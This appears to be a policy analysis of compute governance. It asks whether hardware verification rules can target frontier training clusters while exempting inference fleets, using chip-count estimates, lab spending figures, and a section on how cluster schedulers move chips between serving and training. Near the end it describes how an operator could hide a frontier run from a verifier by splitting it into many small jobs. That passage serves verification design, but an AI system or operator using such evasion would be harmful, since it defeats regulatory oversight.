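# Separating frontier training clusters from inference fleets within large operators' holdings

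## Training clusters, inference fleets and partial coverage

Advanced AI models run on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use accelerators first to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. They then use them to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Training a model at the frontier of capability takes a training cluster, a group of thousands of accelerators on a fast network that all work on the same model at once. An inference fleet may hold as many chips, but it runs many separate copies of finished models that need little communication with one another.

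A few large companies own most of the world's advanced accelerators. A company that owns or runs the data centre is the operator, whether it uses the chips itself or rents them out. Researchers have proposed rules on the hardware that would let an outside party, the verifier, check an operator's claims about what its chips are doing. Such rules could apply to every advanced chip. Targeted coverage would apply them in full only to training clusters, with lighter rules or none for other accelerators. This is difficult because the same chips, in the same racks, can be used for either training or inference.

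### A training step and an inference request

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. To train one, a developer typically places a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and gives each group different text. In the forward pass, each group runs its text through the model, which predicts each next token, and software measures the error. The backward pass uses that error to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Each group's gradient reflects only its own text, so the groups average their gradients over the network that connects them, a step called gradient synchronisation. Every group then makes the same weight update, which keeps the copies identical, and the next step begins.

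The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and the backward pass about four. If one copy of a trillion-weight model is spread across 72 chips, each chip holds about 14 billion weights, whose gradient takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Under the common "ring" method of averaging gradients across copies, each chip sends roughly twice that amount, or about 55 gigabytes, over the network at every step.

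An inference request sends the user's prompt to a single copy of the model. That copy's chips process the whole prompt in one pass and store the intermediate results. They then generate the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each token. There is no backward pass and no gradient, and the weights do not change. The copy needs almost nothing from outside except the prompt, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text. It also keeps running if another copy in the fleet fails.

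The model copies in a real inference fleet are not entirely self-contained. NVIDIA's technical account of its new Rubin platform describes shared storage that lets different machines reuse the stored results of long prompts. But the copies never have to synchronize new weights.

### From the chip to the cluster

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes of memory. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists 278 gigabytes of usable memory per chip in NVIDIA's GB300 system, so one copy of the model needs at least eight chips. The chips exchange data many times during each pass through the model, so they need very fast links.

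According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, a GB300 server, or compute tray, holds four GPUs and two CPUs. A full rack has 72 GPUs, draws up to 142 kilowatts, and links every GPU directly to every other. The rack is the scale-up domain, the small group of GPUs that share the fastest links. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others and receive as much, which NVIDIA advertises as a combined 1.8 terabytes a second.

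The scale-out network joins many racks into one cluster. It gives each GB300 chip a connection of 800 gigabits a second, or 100 gigabytes a second each way, which is a ninth of the chip's speed inside the rack. The comparison in *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) shows both speeds doubling in the next generation, as NVIDIA first announced it. NVIDIA's current product specification is somewhat lower for the links inside the rack. Counting both directions, it lists 3 terabytes a second per chip inside the rack and 0.45 to the outside, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

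A scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest network, can extend beyond one rack. Google Cloud joins 9,600 of its TPU 8t chips by direct high-speed links in what it calls a superpod. This matters for any rule that treats one rack as a natural unit.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls high-bandwidth communication between accelerators "a key requirement" for training state-of-the-art systems. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SemiAnalysis gives the GB300 chip a peak of 5,000 trillion operations a second in eight-bit arithmetic. A rack of 72 chips running at 40 per cent of peak would need about 22 years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A hundred racks, or 7,200 chips, would need about 80 days,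 provided that they can communicate fast enough to work as one machine. Frontier runs have grown a good deal since the order.

The scale-out network lets the hundred racks work as one machine. If each training step covers 50 million tokens, the racks take about 21 seconds to do the arithmetic for the trillion-weight model. Sending 55 gigabytes per chip at 100 gigabytes a second adds about half a second, though engineers can overlap some of that with the arithmetic. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit link, the same exchange takes 44 seconds, and the chips spend most of the run idle. The standard training step therefore needs a fast network, but low-communication methods, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely, loosen this requirement.

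### Stages of development

Only part of building a model resembles that synchronised step. Developers start with experiments, mostly smaller runs that test designs and data before a large run. Pretraining, the typical use of a large training cluster, is the long run in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and software scores them and uses the scores to update the weights. Much of this stage is therefore inference. Fine-tuning adjusts the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Serving runs the finished model for users.

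Hardware makers do not divide their products neatly between training and inference. NVIDIA sells the same Vera Rubin rack for everything from pretraining to serving. Google split its TPU line for the first time in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*. The TPU 8t is for large-scale training, but Google Cloud presents the TPU 8i as a system for both inference and reinforcement learning, which is part of training new models.

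### What hardware rules could require

The lightest duty is registration, which requires an operator to tell an authority which accelerators it has and where they are. Reporting also covers how the operator has connected its chips, or how much computation a training run used. Monitoring gives the verifier evidence beyond the operator's word. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note that companies renting out computing power already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this information is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the computation involved, though they list robustness against evasion as an open problem.

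Built-in controls are the most demanding option. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would work only with a current licence, and encrypted links that could limit how many accelerators an operator can connect. They also discuss hardware that reports its own location or the size of its cluster in a form outsiders can check.

These measures differ widely in readiness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by function and maturity. Ansari judges that billing records are usable now and that customer identity checks are nearly ready. On-chip counters that securely measure computation still require research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years before enough chips carry them. A rule that requires only registration could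 cover every accelerator at modest cost, but the cost of a rule that relies on new tamper-resistant hardware would depend largely on the number of chips in scope.

Monitoring inference fleets also raises concerns about intrusion, because equipment in a serving hall sits close to the prompts and documents of ordinary users. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless design could give governments a tool for surveillance, and that companies will fear for their trade secrets. They want hardware mechanisms to focus on the handful of frontier developers and to spare startups and academic researchers. Heim and colleagues limit their scheme to frontier customers for a similar reason.

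Both proposals draw the line between companies. Targeted coverage is a good deal harder because it would also draw a line inside a single company, between the accelerators that train its models and those that serve them. This requires defining what counts as a training cluster.

### Four meanings of "training cluster"

"Training cluster" can refer to hardware that could train a frontier model, because the operator has enough suitable chips and could connect them. It can refer to hardware that the operator has already configured for training, with the necessary links, switches and software. It can also refer to hardware that is training a model now, or to whatever hardware its owner calls a training cluster.

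These usually coincide in conversation, but they don't have to. The table uses the example of an imaginary hall of 100 identical GB300 racks, which are the same in every row.

| What happens in the hall | Able to train? | Configured to train? | Training now? | Owner's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run spans all 100 racks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training cluster |
| The run ends and every rack serves users; the links stay in place | Yes | Yes | No | Training cluster |
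| The owner disconnects the racks from one another and renames the hall | Yes | No | No | Inference fleet |
| The owner reconnects the racks and starts a new run, but keeps the new name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inference fleet |

A rule that covers any hardware able to train frontier models includes the hall at all times, along with much of any large operator's inference fleet, so targeted coverage would exempt little. If the rule instead depends on current use, it stops covering the hall on the day the training run ends.

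The owner's name for the hall is the easiest evidence to get, but also the weakest. Purchase records and a count of racks largely show what the hardware is able to do. Establishing how it is configured requires checking cables and switch settings, which the operator can change afterwards. Establishing its current use requires ongoing records or measurements, and the answer may vary from rack to rack, because NVIDIA notes that training, post-training and inference often run at the same time on one shared network.

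Something close to the table's second row happened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2026. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, owns a data centre there called Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), which announced that a rival developer would get access to the site, advertised it for "AI training, fine-tuning, inference" and other heavy computing. Anthropic took all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts, and said that this would improve capacity for paying subscribers to its Claude models. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, explained that training had already moved to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

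Colossus 1 also shows that a site's ability to train can be hard to judge. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and that an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations had made matters worse. The mixture slows training because each synchronised step must wait for the slowest chip. Inference copies run independently, so a slow chip in one does not hold up the others. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) put the site at roughly 150,000 NVIDIA H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. It also reported that SpaceXAI was getting only 11 per cent of the chips' theoretical performance, compared with the 40 per cent or more that Meta and Google typically get.

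Those figures come from a report by Mirae Asset Securities, an investment bank, and deserve some caution. The same report estimated that the site could earn $5–6 billion a year in rent, well below the $15 billion a year ($1.25 billion a month) that Constantin gives as the actual rent. Poor efficiency also would not make training there impossible. If the chip counts are roughly right, the site has more H100s than the 100,000 or so chips that O'Gara and colleagues gave in 2025 as typical of frontier training, and a run using only H100s would avoid mixing chip generations. Anthropic says that it both trains and runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, and neither company's announcement rules out training at Colossus 1.

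## The argument for covering only training clusters

The argument for targeted coverage has five premises, and evidence could refute any of them:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large, tightly connected cluster. This is false if a developer can train such a model on a few thousand chips, or on many small groups of chips with slow links between them.
2. Training clusters are a small part of what large operators hold. This is false if they amount to, say, a third or more of a typical large operator's chips.
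3. An operator cannot turn its other chips to frontier training quickly and unnoticed. One demonstration would refute this: an operator that moved enough chips from serving users to training within days, with no sign that an outsider could detect.
4. Outsiders can check which chips are in training clusters and which are not. This is false if an operator can make a training run look like inference in every record and measurement that a verifier can obtain.
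5. What the exempt chips can do is not what the rules aim at. This is false if exempt chips do much of the work of developing new models, or if lawmakers also want to limit the harm from running finished models on a large scale.

A rule covering only training clusters could still work if they turned out to be half of an operator's chips, but it would spare the operator much less cost and intrusion than its supporters expect. If any of the other four premises is false, the rule can miss the activity it is supposed to control.

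The first two premises are largely about quantities, and usable estimates now exist for both. Most come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and training runs.

### The size of a frontier run

Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers of closed models have published little since early 2025, so some of their training runs may well have passed 10<sup>27</sup> operations already. A 90-day run of that size makes a useful example.

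Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster must complete 1.29 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations every second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, the cluster needs a combined peak of 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. An NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The run therefore needs about 325,000 H100s.

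This number is sensitive to the assumptions. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the H100's peak performance and halves the requirement to about 162,000 chips, and extending the run to 180 days has the same effect. Newer chips reduce the count further. In eight-bit arithmetic, about 64,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or roughly 900 racks, could complete the run in 90 days. Lower utilisation raises the count. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links. At 20 per cent, the example run would need 650,000 H100s.

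None of these adjustments makes the run practical on a small cluster. With 5,000 H100s, it would take eight years, even in eight-bit arithmetic. Some clusters used to train well-known models are also too small. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. The example run would take two and a half years on 32,000 H100s at the original settings.

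Single sites have grown large enough to hold such a run. The largest had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months. Its estimates for SpaceX in mid-2026 imply the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s at Colossus 2, so the example run would need less than a third of that site.

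For the largest runs, the arithmetic supports the claim about size well, but it cannot show that the chips must also be tightly connected. That depends on whether low-communication training can match the standard method at this scale.

A developer content to follow the frontier needs far less hardware. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that went public in January 2026, spent about $32 million on final training runs for the models it released in 2025. At their assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would rent 5,000 to 10,000 chips for 90 days. They suggest that such companies can save on experiments by learning from the leaders, and they cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to copy its abilities. A rule with a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips would not cover a company like this.

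### Shares of the world's chips and of one company's

Epoch AI converts different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides each chip's peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic by an H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 add up to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The 325,000 H100s in the example are 1.6 per cent of that.

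Some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware. By the end of the year, it had cut this to weeks. If chips across the industry start operating one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If the lag is two quarters, about 12 million were.

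| Training run | H100s needed | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million operating | Share of 12 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 90 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 325,000 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| The same in eight-bit arithmetic, or over 180 days | 162,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| The same at 20% utilisation | 650,000 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Five times as many operations | 1,625,000 | 8.1% | 10.2% | 13.5% |

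The stock has grown considerably since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of chips sold grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would end the year at about 52 million H100-equivalents, and the example run would need 0.6 per cent of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for six such runs at once.

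But frontier runs have been growing faster than the stock of chips. If runs keep growing fivefold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, the largest run's share of all chips will nearly double every year. A share of 1.6 per cent would become about 12 per cent after three years. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last, because a few laboratories would soon be using most of the world's chips and could then expand only as fast as total production. Even so, a rule written around today's shares could cover a much larger part of the stock by the end of the decade.

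Comparing the example run with the world total also makes the premise look stronger than it should, because the premise is about the holdings of individual companies. The table below compares the run with the computing power that each of five laboratories used in December 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, and OpenAI is the developer of ChatGPT.

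| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use (90% range) | Share needed for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 21% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 27% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 33% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 53% |

These laboratories are not always the operators. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, mostly from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, so the example run would have taken 6.5 per cent of its holdings. Meta owned about 2.3 million,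 so the share would have been 14 per cent.

SpaceX fits the premise much less well. At the end of 2025 its two Memphis sites had about 554,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the example run would have needed well over half of them. The sites have since grown to about 1.4 million, so the run would now need 23 per cent. Covering only training clusters would therefore exempt most of what a company like Google owns, but could leave a large part of a smaller operator's fleet under full rules.

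### Final runs and the rest of development

The example so far counts only one run. Developers also use chips to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of developers' spending on research and development (R&D) compute goes to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, they took total R&D compute spending from the companies' stock market listing documents. They then estimated the number of operations behind each released model and converted this into dollars, using assumed utilisation rates and rental prices. For OpenAI, they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

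Final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI (about $500 million of $5 billion in 2024), 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax.

The comparison covers only three companies, and the error bars are wide. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu also note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting time. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

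Even with these caveats, the finding complicates targeted coverage. A rule that covers only clusters that carry out final training runs would cover few chips, but it may miss most R&D compute, which makes it harder to claim that the exempt chips are irrelevant to the rule's aim. Extending the rule to all R&D compute would capture much more of what developers do, but it would also mean covering many more chips.

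Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D in 2025, and finds weak evidence that Google DeepMind used around a million. If Anthropic split its chips between R&D and other uses in the same proportion as its spending that year, it used about 700,000 for R&D. Together this is roughly 2.6 million, or 16 to 22 per cent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Adding all the chips that Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI had, which certainly overstates their R&D use, raises the total to 4.2 million, or 26 to 35 per cent. Neither total includes any other developers.

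The premise that training clusters are a small part of the total is fairly safe for a single frontier run but much weaker for frontier R&D as a whole.

### Whether most accelerators serve inference

The available spending figures for laboratories that develop frontier models mostly contradict the idea that most accelerators serve inference. People who favour targeted coverage often assume that this idea is true.

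Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total cloud spending in 2024 at $6.8 billion, of which $5 billion went to R&D and a little under $2 billion to serving users. In 2025 the two were roughly equal. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI started from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models and 60 per cent of its $4.5 billion in revenue on serving them. It describes these estimates as somewhat speculative. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents.

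The best evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27 per cent of the total. Tom's Hardware estimated that free use of Claude cost at most another $640 million. This leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its models.

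| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | over 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
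| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

R&D spending covers more than training, because it includes generating data and running models internally, which are both inference. But it shows that laboratories devote much of their hardware to developing models, and often use less of it to serve the public.

Hyperscalers, by contrast, use accelerators for much more than frontier models. Google's finance chief said around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and the company expected just over half in 2026. The cloud half includes compute for running Gemini models for business customers and chips rented to companies such as Anthropic, which may use them for training. The other half serves DeepMind as well as search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 46 per cent of Google's operating chips,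 with a range of 32 to 67 per cent.

Meta uses a large share of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes these systems. That category also covers non-AI spending, so it doesn't show how Meta divides its accelerators. Epoch AI's central guess is that Meta's frontier laboratory had just over half of them, with a range from a third to four-fifths. Recommender systems are also trained on thousands of GPUs, so not all of their chips should be counted as inference.

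Much of the world's hardware belongs to none of these categories. The five laboratories in the earlier table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of the total if 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI suggests that the rest goes to smaller language-model companies, inference with freely downloadable models, and work in areas such as image generation, biology and robotics, but it doesn't estimate how much goes to each. Most of the world's accelerators may serve inference, especially if much of this remainder does, but the published figures neither establish this nor rule it out.

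### Spending, energy, chip-hours and installed chips

Part of the disagreement about the split arises because some people count installed chips at one moment and others count chip-hours over a period. The example run would occupy 19 per cent of OpenAI's December 2025 fleet for 90 days, which is less than 5 per cent of that fleet's chip-hours over a full year. A regulator who wants to know how much hardware a rule would cover needs the share of installed chips, but annual accounts are closer to the share of chip-hours.

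Spending depends on prices as well as the amount of computing used. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter computing costs at $9.9 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year. Anthropic had bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. A use that relies on short-term capacity will therefore make up a larger share of spending than of chips. Google, by contrast, has a cost advantage because it can use its own TPUs without paying a cloud company's profit margin.

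Energy adds another distortion because some chips do more work per watt. In Epoch AI's model, a megawatt supports about 977 H100-equivalents of NVIDIA chips or TPUs, but only 754 of Amazon's Trainium2. Power use also depends on how hard the chips are working, but the capacity figures companies publish give the maximum a site can draw.

These differences can be large. Anthropic spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons, including cheaper chips, less efficient chips, and growth concentrated late in the year. It also notes that OpenAI's estimate of a rival may be biased.

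Accounting rules also affect inference's measured share. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and in 2025 OpenAI did not pay for the chips involved. Epoch AI thinks this hardware may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting all of it would raise inference from about half of OpenAI's 2025 total to 60 per cent. Anthropic pays for the chips when cloud companies sell access to Claude, so its accounts already include them.

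These problems also affect forecasts of the split, and recent trends conflict. The R&D share of OpenAI's compute fell between 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's rose from at least 52 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at least 66 per cent a year later. A forecaster could reasonably expect either serving or R&D to use most of the compute, depending on which company they start from.

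Anthropic's figures may also understate demand for inference, since the company says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it could supply. If it had more chips, it might give more of them to customers. But serving is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Usage can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips serving it.

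No large operator appears to publish how many of its accelerators train models and how many serve them. Google's statement about its cloud business comes closest, but it separates business units rather than types of work. Google also did not say whether "half" refers to chips, power or money. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity but not how it divides it. MiniMax and Z.ai have published separate R&D and serving costs, but they mostly rent their hardware. Anthropic's filing includes the cost of serving customers, but not how the company divides its chips among training, research and serving. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it may not keep separate fleets.

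## Reassigning chips and keeping scheduling records

When one pool of chips does several kinds of work, software called a cluster scheduler assigns each job to particular machines. The scheduler matters to targeted coverage because it makes it easy to move chips from serving to training, which bears on the third premise, and because it keeps records of what ran where, which a verifier could use to test the fourth premise.

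### How a scheduler places work

Every chip in a standard training run takes part in each synchronised step, so the run can't start until all its chips are available. Schedulers therefore use gang scheduling, which gives a job all of its chips at once or none of them. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that does this for Meta across tens of data-centre regions. An engineer submits a job and its requirements, and MAST looks for regions that have the right chips and the training data. It works out a placement in each region, preferably on machines in the same rack or nearby racks, and picks the best one. If too few chips are free, MAST interrupts lower-priority jobs, first saving a checkpoint (a copy of the job's current state) for each so that it can resume later.

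Each team at Meta has a quota of chips. A team can exceed its quota, but the extra jobs run at the lowest priority and may lose their chips at any time. These jobs fill the gaps between more important ones, and Choudhury and colleagues report that 98 per cent of available GPU hours went to jobs. The median GPU job used 16 GPUs and 99 per cent used 128 or fewer, but the largest, a language model's pretraining, used tens of thousands. Such a run can also hold its chips for "a period of months", as Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) reports for Llama 3.

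Serving is more flexible. When demand changes, the operator adds or removes replicas, which are copies of the model. Since replicas hardly communicate, they can run almost anywhere, and operators like to spread them out so that one power failure doesn't stop the service. The fleet has to be large enough for the busiest hours, which leaves chips idle at other times. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from an inference cluster of about 4,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Nearly 95 per cent of the GPUs were busy at the evening peak, but demand before dawn was less than half as high.

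### Lending serving chips to training

Li and colleagues designed a scheduler to use those idle chips, which they first named Aryl and later published as Lyra. The software that manages the inference cluster determines how many servers the cluster can spare, and the training scheduler fills them with jobs. When users return, the inference software requests a number of servers back. The training scheduler first removes chips from elastic jobs, which can continue with fewer, and then interrupts as few other jobs as possible.

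The team tested a prototype on 64 GPUs and simulated a larger system using 15 days of records from ByteDance, covering more than 50,000 jobs. Lending and elastic jobs together cut the average wait for chips by about a third. This is good evidence that lending works for ordinary training jobs, but the large-scale result is a simulation, and the GPUs and models predate the current generation of language models.

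DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the V3 and R1 models, has described a similar practice in its live service. It serves users on all its nodes during the day, then reduces the number of serving nodes at night and gives the rest to research and training, according to its account, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The nodes contain NVIDIA H800s, and DeepSeek chose the same number formats for serving as for training.

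The amount of computing DeepSeek could shift from serving to training was small by frontier standards. DeepSeek reported that on one day in late February 2025, serving occupied 278 eight-chip nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average (relayed in Wenxuecity, 2025). If it used all the nodes freed below that peak for training, it gained about 9,800 chip-hours that day. A month of such days could supply about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take nearly 20 years.

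Lending has since become faster and more varied. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that lends a group of chips to one copy of a model at a time and can take them back within seconds. The workloads that borrow chips include generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. A chip in such a system could process a customer's query and, less than a minute later, generate rollouts that help develop the next model, without running any training code itself.

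A developer planning a frontier run would take chips away from users for weeks rather than rely on spare hours at night. The software would cause little delay. Meta's system typically takes two and a half minutes to set up a job's machines, and ten minutes or more for the largest language-model jobs. The loss to users would be more serious. If about half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents served users at the end of 2025, as its spending suggests, the 325,000-chip example run would have taken over a third of the chips serving users. Customers would probably notice slower responses or tighter limits, unless OpenAI had new chips arriving to replace them.

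These accounts show that moving chips from serving to training is routine, though none describes an operator secretly moving a frontier-sized group. The third premise therefore has to rest on physical and commercial obstacles, or on someone noticing the move.

### What stands in the way

The most important obstacle to reassigning chips is a missing scale-out network. A scheduler can assign 5,000 racks to one job, but it can't create fast links between them. Installing switches and cables takes far longer than starting a job, and an inspector could see the work. But this obstacle exists only where the operator left the network out, and an operator that wants to move chips freely between uses has good reason to install it everywhere.

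Distance is a related problem because, according to Choudhury and colleagues, the bandwidth between Meta's regions is about a tenth of that between data centres within a region. They say that splitting a training job across regions would give unacceptable performance. Meta does now run single jobs across several buildings within a region.

Where the training data is stored matters much less for language models. Meta copies hundreds of petabytes between regions every day for all its training and analytics work. By comparison, the 30 trillion tokens that Meta (2025) says Llama 4 trained on would be about 120 terabytes as plain text. The network connection of a single GB300 chip could carry that in 20 minutes.

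Differences between chips used to be a stronger barrier to reassigning them. ByteDance served its models mainly on NVIDIA T4s, which are much weaker than the V100s it used for training, and only 21 per cent of its training jobs would accept any type of GPU. DeepSeek's account describes no such division. Meta has also said that being able to train on a mixture of hardware types is critical, because cost and shortages can force a developer to use what it has. A chip that could only run inference would be a much firmer limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes inference-only chips among the measures whose development would have to begin early, so a rule can't yet rely on them.

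A cloud company that has rented out its chips can't take them back for its own training run while the contract lasts. The customer, however, may be free to change what it uses them for. Short-term rentals also make it easier to assemble a large group of chips quickly. A single contract turned Colossus 1 from one developer's training site into another developer's source of serving capacity.

### What scheduling records contain

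A scheduler must collect much of what a verifier would want to know in order to place jobs. MAST uses the number and type of chips each job requests, its priority, and its team's quota, and it tracks where jobs are running and for how long. Most large schedulers need similar information, though a verifier could establish different things from different entries.

| Entry in the record | What a verifier can learn | What remains uncertain |
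|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Whether one job is large enough for a frontier run | Whether several jobs belong to the same run |
| Start, end and interruptions | Chip-hours used | How much computation the chips did in that time |
| Placement | Whether the chips share a fast network | Whether the job exchanged gradients over it |
| Owner and priority | Who is responsible, and how urgent the job was | What the owner wanted the result for |
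| Job name or category | How the operator describes the job | Whether the description is accurate |

Cloud providers may be able to fill some of these gaps from their billing records and basic technical data, which Heim and colleagues think are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference. Without the customer's code and data, though, a provider can't determine finer details, such as what data a model trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

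This is a claim about what is technically likely, not a result from a working system. It is still encouraging for targeted coverage, which requires only a coarse distinction between training and inference.

Meta's published statistics show why even this coarse line can be hard to draw from the records. In MAST, a single "training workload" may include a job that trains the model, another that prepares the data, and an evaluator job that runs inference to test the result. Around 30 per cent of MAST's workloads train on ordinary processors, without GPUs. A verifier who counted everything labelled "training" would include much that has nothing to do with frontier models.

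Records that list chips by cluster can also wrongly count training chips as inference chips. Under ByteDance's plan, a borrowed server still belongs to the inference cluster while it trains a model, so these records would misclassify it until it was returned. A system like *ModelLess* makes classification harder, because the borrowed chip may be generating rollouts that another machine uses for training.

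A long run may also appear in the records as many separate jobs. Half of Meta's GPU jobs ran for 20 minutes or less before they ended or lost their chips, and the average workload was interrupted once. A run that lasts for months will stop and restart many times. To recognise it, a verifier has to connect entries that may differ in name, size and machines used.

An operator could deliberately disguise a large run by recording it as many small jobs. If it split a 30,000-chip run into jobs of 128 chips, the records would show about 235 jobs, and none would look unusual in a system that starts tens of thousands of workloads a day. But the run would still occupy 30 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 chips. Splitting a run does not reduce the total chip-hours it consumes, so total use is a better starting point than individual jobs.

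### Compute accounting

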